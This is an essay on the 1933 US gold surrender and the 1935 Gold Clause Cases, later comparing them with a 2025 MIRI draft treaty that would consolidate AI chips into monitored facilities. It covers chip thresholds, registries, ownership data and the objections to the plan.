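By June 1933 the government had told owners to deliver their gold, but many creditors still had contracts that promised them payment in gold. Congress passed a joint resolution, which Roosevelt signed on June 5, that banned gold clauses from new contracts and declared existing ones "against public policy". The resolution let debtors settle any debt, old or new, by paying the same number of dollars in any legal tender. Constituting America's *Gold Clause Cases (1935)* describes Congress as refusing to recognise debts that required payment in gold, but the debts remained valid without the gold clause.

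The Resolution voided clauses that required payment in gold coin or in paper money equal to the value of the gold, including those in the federal government's own bonds. It exempted currency, so it did not cancel the promise printed on gold certificates.

In *Norman v. Baltimore & Ohio Railroad Co.* (1935), Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes reprinted the reasons Congress gave. The House banking committee objected that gold clauses were routine in nearly every American bond and loan, though it thought a few would do no harm. People were hoarding gold and moving money abroad, and the committee believed no currency could work well while billions of dollars of debt called for the one kind of money everyone wanted to keep. The Senate committee gave a more technical reason. A law of May 12 had been meant to make all currency legal tender for every debt, but its wording left doubt about debts with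 gold clauses.

Lawyers in the cases estimated that at least $75 billion of debt carried gold clauses, with $3 billion to $4 billion of interest due each year. The Treasury's whole gold stock in early 1934, about 200 million ounces, was worth about $4.1 billion at the old price, so creditors could not all have collected gold. If they had collected its value in paper money after the price rose 69 percent, debtors would have owed about $52 billion more. A government that wanted to lighten debts by devaluing the dollar therefore had to remove the clauses first.

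The Treasury itself was slow to stop promising payment in gold. On May 2, 1933, the day after the deadline for households to deliver their gold, it issued more than $550 million of notes payable in gold coin, as McReynolds (1935) pointed out in his dissent in the *Gold Clause Cases*.

### The four claims

The sums in dispute ranged from the price of a pair of shoes to a small fortune. The last column shows what each creditor claimed the gold promise was worth in devalued dollars.

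| Creditor | What the creditor held | Paid or offered | Claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norman | One interest coupon from a railroad bond | $22.50 | $38.10 |
| Bankers Trust and other trustees | Railroad bonds of $1,000 each | $1,000 a bond | About $1,693 a bond |
| Nortz | Gold certificates | $106,300 | $170,634.07 |
| Perry | A federal Liberty bond | $10,000 | $16,931.25 |

The Bankers Trust figure is calculated from the change in the gold dollar because the trustees asked for gold coin of the 1903 standard and the opinion gives no total in paper money.

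### Private debts

Norman's coupon came from a bond that the Baltimore & Ohio Railroad had issued in 1930, and it fell due on February 1, 1934, the day after Roosevelt raised the price of gold. The other bonds dated from 1903. The Missouri Pacific Railroad had taken over the company that issued them and then gone bankrupt. The federal government and the Reconstruction Finance Corporation were also creditors of Missouri Pacific, and they joined the case to oppose the gold clause. Besides their interest in monetary policy, they had a financial interest in the result, since a larger payment to the bondholders could have left less for the other creditors.

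Hughes first decided what the clauses meant. The Baltimore & Ohio argued that it had promised only gold coin, and so owed no equivalent in paper once coin was unobtainable. Hughes thought the parties had instead meant to fix a measure of value that would protect the lender if the dollar weakened. But he also held that the bonds were contracts to pay money, not to deliver gold as a commodity, which placed them within Congress's monetary power.

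Hughes derived that power from several constitutional powers together, including those to coin money, borrow, tax and regulate commerce. The Court had already relied on this combination after the Civil War, when it let Congress make paper notes legal tender for existing debts. Hughes also recalled that Congress had cut the weight of the gold dollar by about 6 percent in 1834. Creditors received that much less gold on existing debts, he noted, and nobody had treated the change as a taking of their property.

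The creditors' best argument was that they had bargained for protection against exactly this risk. Hughes replied that private parties cannot put a subject beyond the reach of Congress by making a contract about it. Contracts about matters that Congress controls, he wrote, have a "congenital infirmity". He cited the case of a railroad that had settled a damages claim in 1871 by promising a free pass. After Congress passed a new railroad law in 1906, the Court refused to enforce the promise, although it had been lawful when the railroad made it.

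The remaining question was whether gold clauses interfered with monetary policy. The Court deferred to Congress's judgment on this unless it was arbitrary or capricious, a test that governments usually pass. Hughes thought the interference was plain. Railroads collected fares and cities collected taxes in the new dollars. Under the gold clauses they would have had to pay $1.69 for every dollar they had borrowed, while still collecting the same number of dollars in fares and taxes.

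Norman's lawyers had asked whether Congress, which also sets weights and measures, could let someone who owed a bushel of wheat deliver half a bushel. Hughes did not address the comparison, but his finding that the bonds promised money partly answers it, because Congress defines what a dollar is, while wheat has a use that no statute creates. The answer is incomplete because the lenders had added the gold clause so that their claim would not depend on Congress's definition of the dollar.

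### Nortz's gold certificates

Nortz was the only one of the four creditors who had surrendered anything. On January 17, 1934, the final deadline under the Treasury's orders, he presented $106,300 of gold certificates and asked for gold coin. The Treasury refused, so he gave up the certificates under protest and accepted the same amount in ordinary currency. He then sued in the Court of Claims, which heard claims for money against the federal government.

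He valued gold at $33.43 an ounce and claimed the difference of $64,334.07. His petition counted 5,104.22 ounces, but $106,300 represented about 5,143 ounces at $20.67 each, so he claimed slightly less than he could have under his own theory. The government did not dispute the facts but argued that, even if true, they gave him no right to be paid.

The Court of Claims asked the Supreme Court three questions. It wanted to know whether Nortz was entitled to more money, whether a gold certificate was a contract on which he could sue, and whether the compulsory delivery was a taking under the Fifth Amendment. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Nortz v. United States* (1935), Hughes answered only the question about money. His reasoning ran as follows:

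1. A gold certificate is currency. It promised dollars, payable in gold coin, and was not a receipt for bullion that the Treasury was storing for its owner.
2. The Court of Claims could not hear a suit for a token sum, so Nortz had to show an actual loss.
3. Congress could require people to deliver their gold coin, bullion and certificates. Nortz's lawyers had conceded this and disputed only the price.
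4. Nortz could not claim to be better off than if the Treasury had honoured the certificates and given him gold coin.
5. In that event he would have had to return the coin at once for the same number of paper dollars, because he had no licence to keep it. He could not have exported it or dealt in it either.
6. On January 17 the legal gold dollar still contained 23.22 grains of pure gold, and the law required all currency to be kept equal to it. The paper dollars he received were therefore legally equal to the coin he had asked for.
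7. The price of $33.43 did not help him, because there was no free market for gold in the United States and he had no right to sell abroad.

Hughes concluded that Nortz had lost nothing. He thought it unnecessary to decide whether a certificate was a contract, and he called the question about a taking "academic".

The argument rests on two claims of unequal strength. One is that Nortz could not have kept the coin. On its own, that claim proves too much, because it would imply that a holder lost nothing even if the Treasury had ordered people to deliver gold at half its face value. A holder of $106,300 in certificates would then have received $53,150. If the Treasury had first paid him in coin, he would have had to return the coin for the same amount.

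The equality of coin and paper kept the reasoning from going that far. Hughes could say that a dollar of currency was legally worth a dollar of gold coin, and that the Treasury had paid dollar for dollar. But the two were equal only in law. According to Nortz's lawyers, the government was paying American mines $34.45 an ounce on the day he surrendered his certificates. Two weeks later, Roosevelt cut the gold in the dollar by 41 percent.

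### Perry's Liberty bond

John M. Perry, who argued his own case, held a $10,000 bond from the Fourth Liberty Loan of 1918, which helped pay for the First World War. The government had promised to pay the principal and interest in gold coin "of the present standard of value". The Treasury called the bond for repayment in April 1934. Perry presented it in May and demanded either 10,000 gold dollars of the old weight or $16,931.25 in currency. The Treasury offered him $10,000.

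In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Perry v. United States* (1935), Hughes rejected the government's argument that no Congress could give up a later Congress's power over money. Private contracts yield to the powers of Congress, but here Congress had promised payment in gold under one of those powers, the power to borrow "on the credit of the United States". If Congress could change the standard of payment whenever the standard became inconvenient, he reasoned, it could also change the amount, and the credit of the United States would be a worthless pledge. He also relied on section 4 of the Fourteenth Amendment, which forbids questioning the validity of the public debt. Congress had adopted that section with Civil War debts in mind, but Hughes read it as covering later bonds too. The Joint Resolution was therefore unconstitutional as applied to Perry's bond.

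Perry still received nothing extra. Hughes treated the suit as one for breach of contract, in which a plaintiff can recover only his actual loss. Perry could not have exported gold coin or sold it freely, so the coin was worth to him only what he could lawfully do with it in the United States, which in practice meant spending it as money. He had not tried to show that being paid $10,000 in currency had reduced his buying power. Paying him $16,931.25 would therefore have been, in Hughes's words, "an unjustified enrichment".

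By May 1934 the gold dollar contained less gold, so Hughes could not rely on the old weight as he had against Nortz. He looked to buying power instead but did not say from what date to measure it, and the result depends on the date. Government lawyers calculated that $16,931.25 in 1934 would buy 2.87 times as much as $10,000 had bought in 1918. That implies that the $10,000 Perry was offered would buy about 1.7 times as much as in 1918, so a lender who had held the bond since then had lost no buying power. Measured from the spring of 1933, when prices were near their lowest, $10,000 had lost buying power by January 1934. Making up the loss would have taken about $500 at consumer prices or $2,100 at wholesale prices, both far below the additional $6,931.25 that Perry wanted.

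Perry had anticipated this kind of argument. He argued that in any long loan one side bears the risk that money will change in value, and that lenders usually bear the risk that it will fall. The government, he said, had accepted that risk by putting the gold clause in its bond, and now it was handing the loss back to the lender after causing it. Hughes agreed that the promise was meant to protect lenders from a weaker dollar, but he did not explain why it should be worth only the buying power of the dollars actually paid when its terms fixed a weight of gold.

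### Stone's concurrence and McReynolds's dissent

Justice Harlan Fiske Stone agreed with the majority's result but refused to join the part of Hughes's opinion on the binding force of federal bonds. He thought the government's refusal to pay was a repudiation, and he deplored it. But he believed that Congress had used its power over money to make the government immune from the claim, just as it had relieved the railroads. He thought it would not help Perry to hear that he had "an inviolable right" when the Court would give him no remedy. He also feared that Hughes's language might obstruct a return to gold payments at a lower weight.

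Stone also noticed a gap in the reasoning about loss. The ban on owning gold did not stop Perry from holding $16,931.25 in paper money. Only the Joint Resolution prevented the Treasury from paying him that amount. If the Resolution was void for federal bonds, as Hughes held, it was unclear why the ban on gold should limit a payment in paper. Stone avoided this problem by accepting that the Resolution was effective.

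Justice James McReynolds dissented, joined by Justices Van Devanter, Sutherland and Butler. He thought the measures of 1933 and 1934 formed one plan to cancel debts and bring all the country's gold into the Treasury in exchange for paper worth much less. As evidence he quoted the devaluation amendment's sponsor in the Senate, who said it might transfer almost $200 billion from one class to another. If Congress could shrink the gold dollar by 41 percent and cancel the clauses that guarded against it, McReynolds argued, it could shrink the dollar to a single grain of gold. The "profit" on the Treasury's gold could then be $20 billion instead of $2.8 billion.

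Hughes, the three Justices who joined him fully, and all four dissenters concluded that the government had no power to cancel the clause in Perry's bond. Eight of the nine Justices therefore thought the government had broken a binding promise, but five refused to order it to pay. McReynolds wrote of this outcome, "Default is thus made both easy and safe!"

### Measuring a loss in a closed market

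The objection to the finding of no loss is that the government itself created the conditions that supported it. In the spring of 1933 officials banned the export and free sale of gold, then required owners to deliver it. When Nortz asked for the value of his gold, government lawyers argued that it was worth no more to a man who could neither keep nor sell it. McReynolds compared this to a debtor who hides his assets and then pleads that his creditors cannot reach them.

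Nortz's lawyers made the same point with an example from the First World War, when the government commandeered the entire output of many factories. They asked whether it could have set any price it liked by forbidding the factories to sell to anyone else and then declaring its own offer the only price available. They implied that no court would have accepted that, and they cited earlier decisions requiring payment at market value.

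The government replied that money is a special kind of property. Unlike a factory's steel, whose value the law does not create, a gold coin circulates at its face value because the law makes it legal tender. In 1910, in the Philippine silver coin case that Woolsey later followed, the Court had held that the owner of a coin takes it subject to limits that public policy may require. On this view, the export ban was a lawful regulation with its own purpose, and the government owed nothing for it. The ban had already removed any profit Nortz might have made in London before the Treasury asked for his certificates, so the surrender only exchanged one kind of American money for another at face value.

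This explains well why Nortz could not claim the London price just because the government had stopped him from exporting. It does less to justify the price of a compulsory delivery. McReynolds accepted that Congress could forbid the export of coins without compensation, but he denied that it could therefore make owners hand over their coins for whatever the government offered. The government's reply is weaker still for gold bars, which were not legal tender and had no face value, and the government was paying miners a higher price for them.

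Much of the disagreement is about what to compare the owner's position with. Government lawyers argued, citing an earlier ruling, that compensation should leave an owner as well off as if nothing had been taken. If the whole gold programme had never happened, gold would probably have stayed near $20.67 and Nortz would have lost little. If the government had raised the price of gold but let him redeem his certificates and keep the coin, he would have owned an asset that was about to rise by 69 percent. Hughes instead imagined Nortz receiving the coin but still having to surrender it. Because both sides of that comparison include the compulsory surrender, it leaves out any loss that the surrender caused.

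Congress had shown that it could calculate such losses. In June 1934 it credited the government of the Philippines, then an American possession, with $23,862,750.78. The sum was the increase in the dollar value of the gold that the Philippine government's deposits in American banks had been worth before the revaluation. McReynolds cited the payment as proof that the loss was real and easy to measure. The payment undercuts the idea that someone who held dollars through the revaluation had lost nothing, though it does not show that the Constitution required Congress to pay.

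### Whether the Court upheld the surrender

The opinions in the Gold Clause Cases did not go as far as upholding the surrender order. Norman and the railroad trustees had only promises of gold, and Perry had a bond. In the case of Norman and the trustees, the U.S. Supreme Court expressly limited itself to a "single point", the effect of the Joint Resolution on existing contracts. Nobody asked the Court to order the return of gold coins or bars, or to decide what the government should have paid for them.

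Nortz came closest, but his lawyers accepted that Congress could make everyone deliver their gold and argued only about compensation. One of the three questions put to the U.S. Supreme Court was whether the delivery was a taking, and Hughes left it unanswered. Nortz had also obeyed the Treasury's orders of December 1933 and January 1934, not Executive Order 6102, so Woolsey's doubt about whether Roosevelt had the authority to demand gold in April 1933 was not before the Justices. McReynolds confirmed that the dissenters had not considered the demand for gold either, because it was "not now challenged".

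The common claim still has some merit. Hughes wrote, and a majority of the Court agreed, that the powers Nortz's lawyers had conceded "could not be successfully challenged". His argument also depended on this, because if the delivery orders had been void, Nortz could have kept the coin and the reasoning about his loss would have failed. A lower court in 1935 would have had little doubt about how the Justices would rule on a direct challenge to the duty to deliver.

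The amount owed for physical gold was less certain. The Supreme Court had assumed the surrender was lawful and found that one certificate holder had lost nothing, but it left it to a lower court to apply that finding to coins. Hand did so in 1936, when he held that the face amount of the Swiss company's double eagles was enough.

Writers on gold sometimes conflate the ban on private ownership with the gold clause rulings. Holzer (2009), *How Americans Lost Their Right to Own Gold and Became Criminals*, republishes a law review article he wrote in 1973, when the ban was still in force. The loss in his title came from the statutes and orders of 1933 and 1934. The right to own gold coin without a licence was already gone by February 1935, and the Supreme Court took its absence as a starting point in its rulings.

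### What followed

The administration was not sure it would win. While the Justices deliberated, Roosevelt prepared orders to close the stock exchanges and drafted a radio address borrowing Abraham Lincoln's warning against letting the Supreme Court fix government policy. *The Gold Clause Cases and Constitutional Necessity* (Magliocca, 2012) uses the episode to study how officials behave when the rule of law and necessity conflict, according to the abstract in Legal History Blog's *Magliocca on the Gold Clause Cases* (2010). Baude (2015) replied that the planned resistance was less lawless than it looks and roughly consistent with courts' power to bind the government through their judgments. Either way, the plans make the rulings a little less reassuring as precedent, because a government that wins a case may have been prepared to disregard a defeat.

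The amount of money at stake explains the preparations. About $12 billion of federal debt still carried the gold clause when the lawyers argued Perry's case. Paying $1.69 on the dollar would have cost an extra $8.3 billion as those bonds fell due, nearly three times the government's whole gain from revaluing its gold. The extra cost to private debtors would have been far larger. According to Magliocca's abstract, Congress had passed the Joint Resolution to prevent a wave of bankruptcies after falling prices made debts much harder to repay.

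Hughes had found that Perry "has not shown, or attempted to show" a loss of buying power, so another bondholder could still try to prove one. Congress prevented such suits in August 1935 by withdrawing the government's consent to be sued over gold clauses or over losses from the change in the dollar, as Stone had predicted it could. The government's promise remained binding in theory, but bondholders could not enforce it in court.

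When the Treasury called gold-clause bonds for early repayment, some holders refused paper money and then claimed interest for the period after the call, as if the bonds were still unpaid. In *Smyth v. United States*, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the holders in all three suits before it.

Scholars disagree about what to call the result. Law & Liberty's *Abandoning Gold and the Constitution?*, an essay that draws on Sebastian Edwards's history *American Default* (2018), calls it the great debt default of 1933 to 1935 and criticizes constitutional lawyers for largely overlooking it. "Default" is a fair word for the government's own bonds, since eight Justices thought it had broken its promise. It fits the railroads less well, because they paid what the law now required of them. Long (2025) reads the ruling on Perry's bond as a finding that he lacked standing, meaning the right to bring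 a claim at all. Hughes did not use that modern label. He objected that Perry had proved no damage in a court that could not award a token sum. The difference matters to anyone relying on the case, because a better-documented loss might have satisfied Hughes, at least until Congress ended such suits.

Congress never repaid the creditors who lost in 1935, but it allowed gold clauses again in 1977, almost three years after it had let Americans own gold. Dam (1983), in *From the Gold Clause Cases to the Gold Commission*, reviewed half a century of monetary law and suggested that a country is least able to return to gold in the economic conditions that make people want to. The 1977 law applied only to obligations issued after it passed. Courts therefore refused to revive the clause in railroad bonds bought before 1933, although in 2008 a federal appeals court enforced one in an old lease that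 had changed hands after the law took effect.

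## The proposal to gather AI chips into monitored facilities

The gold order matters as a precedent for AI chips only if some government wants to collect the chips. The most detailed plan for doing so comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, California. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) contains a draft treaty under which governments would gather most of the world's AI chips in facilities open to inspectors.

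### What the agreement is for

The drafters want to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, which they describe as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They expect it to cause human extinction if developers build it with present methods, and they argue that even a 10 percent chance of extinction would justify a halt, possibly for decades.

Developers make AI models more capable partly by using more computation to train them. The agreement would therefore ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, slightly less than the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors, who would have to be on site. Smaller runs would need no permission. The agreement would also ban research into better training methods, but people could keep using existing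 models.

The United States and China would lead the agreement, and neither would take the other's word that it was complying. Large training runs need thousands of specialised chips, so the drafters chose to verify the limits by monitoring the chips. Inspectors would at first need physical access, because current chips cannot reliably report their activity. Drawing on 2024 work by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, the drafters estimated that it would take two to five years to develop on-chip monitoring that a capable state could not secretly defeat. After that, governments might not need to gather chips.

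The draft has no legal force. The drafters call the text illustrative and the numbers guesses, and wrote that neither the United States nor China was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), from May, still presents it as an example of what governments could sign. In August, Barnett (2026), one of the drafters, described consolidation in *The Closing Window* as something governments may eventually want, and asked whether they would still be able to do it by then.

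Other advocates of limits on AI training would leave the chips where they are. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a global registry of chips, licences that chips need to run, and hardware that caps the number of operations. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, of which only the MIRI draft includes gathering chips into monitored facilities.

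### What Article V would require

Article V places duties on governments, which would have to pass domestic laws that bind chip owners. It applies to every covered chip cluster, meaning a set of AI chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s or more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, the amount 16 H100s hold. Chips belong to the same cluster if they are in the same place, are in machines connected at more than 25 gigabits a second, or work together on a task. Three servers with eight H100s each would count as a cluster of 24 simply because they were in one building.

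Each government would have to:

- find all its covered clusters, make an inventory of them and consolidate them in declared facilities within 120 days of the agreement taking effect;
- submit a register by the same deadline, with the location, type and number of the chips, the links between them and any serial numbers, then update it at least every 90 days;
- give at least 14 days' notice before moving AI chips, wait for approval and let inspectors watch the transfer;
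- treat broken and surplus chips as working ones until it has destroyed them under supervision.

A body of technical staff would receive the registers and approve the transfers. A council, initially made up of the United States and China, would oversee it, and either country could veto its decisions. The facilities would have to be easy for inspectors to reach, for instance within 12 hours of an international airport, and governments would have to keep the number of sites small enough to monitor.

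A university laboratory with 64 H100s, for example, would have to declare the chips to its government, which would enter them in the register. The chips would probably then go to a larger data centre, where the laboratory could use them over a network. It could not keep 16 of them on campus as an allowance, because Article V forbids splitting up a cluster to get below the limit, whereas under the April 1933 order an owner with $400 in gold coin could apparently keep the first $100. The laboratory could still run existing models on its chips. But at the speeds the drafters assume, 64 H100s would reach 10²² operations in less than two days, so it would need approval for all but small training runs.

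### How the drafters chose 16 chips

The limit of 16 chips is based on how long an unmonitored cluster would take to do something the agreement restricts. An H100 can perform about 1,978 trillion operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format that developers use to speed up training. The drafters assume that the chips average half their top speed, so 16 of them would perform about 1.58 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. At that rate, an unregistered cluster would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² operations, above which training needs approval, and about two years to reach 10²⁴, above which training is illegal.

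Cost was another reason, since 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and very few private individuals would own enough chips to fall under the rule. The drafters also considered enforcement, because small clusters are much harder to find than large ones. They expected even a threshold of 16 to be hard to enforce and thought it might have to fall to eight.

Appendix D of the draft describes how governments could locate the chips, starting with the largest clusters. The table combines the appendix's schedule with the drafters' estimates of training time.

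| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach 10²² operations | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Registered by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 2 minutes | About 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 117 days | 32 years | Never |

Except for the very largest clusters, the schedule gives governments roughly as long to register a cluster as the cluster would need to complete a prohibited run. An owner who started a run on the day the agreement took effect could be close to finishing it by the registration deadline.

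Article V sets a deadline of 120 days for every covered cluster, but Appendix D allows two years for those with between 16 and 100 H100-equivalents. The drafters also suggest a staged deadline starting with the largest data centres, but warn that a slower process would give states more time to hide chips. This order would leave relatively few chips until the end, because the largest clusters contain most of them.

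### Private ownership under the draft

In 1933 owners had to give up title to their gold and accept other money in exchange, whereas the draft does not require governments to take ownership of any chips. Data centres with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could stay where they were, under the same owners, once the authorities had installed security and monitoring equipment. Clusters of fewer than 1,000 would move to larger facilities, and their owners would use them remotely, as customers of cloud companies already do. The draft sets no general rule for clusters between these sizes, but if inspectors could not adequately secure a site, its chips would be moved to another one.

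Owners would still lose much of their control. Inspectors could watch the chips continuously, limit the speed of connections between them, and require the operator to rerun a declared task to show that it had described the task honestly. If inspectors could not verify what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off, so a company could keep legal title to a data centre that it was not allowed to use.

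Appendix D suggests that governments offer to buy chips outright or subsidise electricity for owners who place theirs in monitored facilities. Governments could also buy broken chips at a reduced price so that nobody repairs them. For the United States, it suggests that consolidation might rely on eminent domain, the government's power to take private property for public use if it pays compensation. That would go further than the rest of the plan requires, since large data centres would remain private.

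### How many chips there are and who owns them

Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, has produced the most detailed public estimates of the chip stock, using company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports. Early this year it estimated that there were more than 15 million H100-equivalents worldwide, needing over 10 gigawatts of power, or roughly twice what New York City uses, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Koopmanschap and Barten take a larger total of 20.2 million from Epoch AI's data on owners. They call these chips, but the unit is almost certainly H100-equivalents, because the numbers match the shares of computing capacity that Epoch AI publishes. The number of physical chips would be different, since one of Google's newest processors counts as about 2.3 H100s.

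At the 2025 price of $500,000 for 16 H100s, 20.2 million of them would cost about $630 billion. That probably overstates the value of the stock, because newer chips provide the same capacity for less money.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) attributes about 5 million H100-equivalents to Google, mostly chips it designed itself. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest American owners held a 71 percent share at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. The table applies these shares to the total of 20.2 million and takes the figures for China and other owners from Koopmanschap and Barten.

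| Owner, end of 2025 | H100-equivalents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 million | 25% |
| Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | 9.3 million | 46% |
| Other companies that Epoch AI tracks, such as xAI | 1.4 million | 7% |
| Chinese companies | 1.1 million | just over 5% |
| All other owners | 3.4 million | 17% |

A government that could get five companies to cooperate would therefore have access to more than two thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. The Treasury could not collect gold coin this way in 1933, because it was scattered among an unknown number of households. But the 3.4 million H100-equivalents in the last row belong to a mixture of smaller companies and unidentified owners, and they would be enough for more than 200,000 clusters of 16. Epoch AI's figures for China also leave out smuggled chips, which Scher and colleagues think probably amount to between 100,000 and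 1 million H100s.

The companies best known for AI mostly rent their chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents and Anthropic about 1.2 million, and that both own very little of this hardware. A consolidation order would therefore fall mainly on the companies that rent chips to them. It could also affect investors and lenders who have never operated a data centre, because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that a data centre may belong partly to outside investors or serve as collateral for a loan.

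Epoch AI's data on who owns chips also does not cover where they are, and American companies often build data centres abroad. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that auditors trace a random sample of chips through contracts, shipping documents and the records of the receiving facility. It rejects tracing every chip as infeasible, partly because responsibility is hard to establish once third parties resell them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) gives a more favourable assessment of a registry that would assign each advanced chip an identifier and follow it until its destruction, since fewer than two dozen factories made such chips in 2023. The two conclusions are compatible because a registry can start with new chips as they leave the factory. Article V, however, would also require a list of chips that companies have already sold, some of them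 several times.

### How quickly chips age

A double eagle contained as much gold in 1933 as when it was minted, whereas Scher and colleagues put the working life of an AI chip at typically only a few years. Buyers switch to newer chips even sooner. By January, Nvidia's newer B300 chip was bringing in most of the company's AI revenue, while the H100's share had dropped below 10 percent. These figures don't measure resale prices, but a chip that few customers still want new is unlikely to hold its price.

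The stock of AI chips is also growing so fast that older chips soon become a small part of it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. An H100 stored for two years while officials debated what to do with it would lose much of its commercial value.

An old H100 that still works performs as many operations as it did when new, so its ability to train a model would not fall in the same way. Better training methods would make it more dangerous in the drafters' terms, because the same number of operations would produce a more capable model. This is one reason Article V would cover chips that their owners no longer want.

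### Objections and replies

The drafters argue that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. They are answering sceptics who ask why governments should hunt for existing chips when new ones will soon outnumber them. The argument is right for a rule meant to prevent even one prohibited training run, since the drafters estimate that 1,000 hidden H100s could complete such a run in 12 days. It would be weaker for a government that only wanted to slow AI development, since that government could tolerate some hidden chips.

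The limit of 16 chips may not last. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of capability to a third each year. If that continued for three years, 16 H100s could train a model that needs 432 today, and governments would have to lower the limit to less than one H100 to keep the capability it allows the same. Barnett cites estimates of annual progress ranging from threefold to sixtyfold. The drafters address this problem with the ban on research, which they admit is normally a bad idea. Consolidation therefore depends on a separate and more intrusive policy. Officials in 1933 did not have this problem, because no discovery could make a small amount of gold worth as much to the government as a large one.

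The drafters concede that the agreement would impose costs on industry and financial markets and give up both the American lead in AI and useful systems that developers would otherwise build. These costs would depend on how well monitoring worked. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 computing capacity about equally between research and running models for customers. If inspectors could tell these uses apart, the company could keep serving customers, and the ban would end the current use of up to half its capacity, or roughly 870,000 H100-equivalents. Some of that hardware could serve more customers, but investors had paid for it partly in the hope of better models. If inspectors could not tell the uses apart, they might have to shut everything down. Barnett acknowledges that this would eliminate the economic benefit of the chips and make restraint much more expensive.

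The drafters think these drawbacks are justified because racing towards superintelligence is riskier. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10 percent would probably agree, but someone who thinks it negligible would see a very burdensome rule with little benefit, however Article V was designed.

The plan would also let governments control the places where AI runs and track researchers, and they could abuse these powers. The drafters reply that the present course is worse for liberty, since superintelligence could leave one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology. They suggest keeping the new powers narrow, sharing control among countries and requiring transparency. Their comparison is persuasive only if superintelligence is otherwise likely to arrive soon. The gold rules are a reason for caution about how long such powers last, since licensing that began in a banking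 emergency continued for four decades.

Other critics argue that the agreement is too lenient, because a country that kept its chips could abandon the agreement and quickly resume training. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more. The agreement lets chips survive so that people can keep using existing AI, and relies on inspections and the threat of enforcement to deter countries from resuming training. Gathering the chips in known places would also make it easier for other countries to disable them.

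Countries that did not join could carry on developing AI. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, it might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A joint halt by the United States and China might gain a couple of years if nobody enforced it elsewhere. In a separate reply, MIRI argues that a coalition could deter outsiders without every country joining if it controlled advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. Members might also resist inspection of their military data centres. The draft agreement would allow fewer foreign inspectors and more automated monitoring at sensitive sites, which would make it easier to accept but harder to trust.

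Barnett adds that waiting is also risky, because chips may spread too widely for anyone to gather them. He also warns that states expecting a ban might stockpile chips. Appendix D would have governments prepare openly, so that companies could install monitoring equipment before the agreement took effect. These preparations would also alert anyone who wanted to hide chips, much as talk of devaluation in early 1933 gave people a reason to withdraw gold from the banks.

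## Whether the 1933 method of collection would work for AI chips

No government has yet ordered private owners to hand in AI chips, so how the 1933 rules would work for them must be inferred from the gold record and from what investigators have learned about tracing chips. That evidence suggests that most of the 1933 administrative procedures would work with adjustments, but that a government could not be as tolerant of missing chips as the US government was of missing coin.

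| Feature of the gold rules | Counterpart for chips | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Banks as collecting points | Distributors, data centres and cloud operators | In changed form |
| $100 exemption | 16 H100-equivalents | In changed form, with a ban on pooling |
| Sworn returns | Register of clusters | Yes, but before collection |
| Payment of transport costs | Payment for moving and reinstalling chips | Yes, at higher cost |
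| Hardship extensions | More time for hospitals or laboratories | In changed form, with the chips off or under watch |
| Licences for dentists and jewellers | Licences for permitted computing | In changed form, with continuous monitoring |
| Delivery order from the official named in the statute | The same | Yes |
| Tolerance of missing gold | Tolerance of missing chips | No, if the aim is to stop every large training run |
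| Threat to publish names | Publicity for companies that hold back | Mostly no |
| Export ban before the delivery order | The same | Yes, if the ban also covers new orders |

### Collecting points

Banks were well suited to collecting gold for Roosevelt because they already handled money and needed the government's permission to operate. No single kind of business is as well suited to collecting chips. Distributors know who bought them, data centres have the power and cooling to run them, and cloud operators already rent computing to customers who never see the hardware.

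In March 1933 the reserve banks refused to help a member bank until it had handed over its gold. Nvidia could put roughly similar pressure on its customers, since many of them want its next chips. It recently said it would require certain cloud providers outside the United States to use its technology for tracking chips, according to *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, a Reuters report in The Standard. A government could have chipmakers sell new hardware only to companies that had registered their old hardware. This would give companies that expect to keep buying a reason to register, but it would do little about someone who already had enough chips for one secret project.

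Storing surrendered chips would be harder than storing gold was in 1933. The $338 million of gold coin that owners returned by January 1934 would have made a block of about 33 cubic metres, and banks already had vaults, but chips need electricity if people want to keep using them. Smaller companies and unidentified owners hold about 3.4 million H100-equivalents, and moving a tenth of that capacity would require data centres with about 340 megawatts to spare. Scher and colleagues accept that locating large data centres might take days or weeks but that moving chips could take longer, because someone might have to build space for them first.

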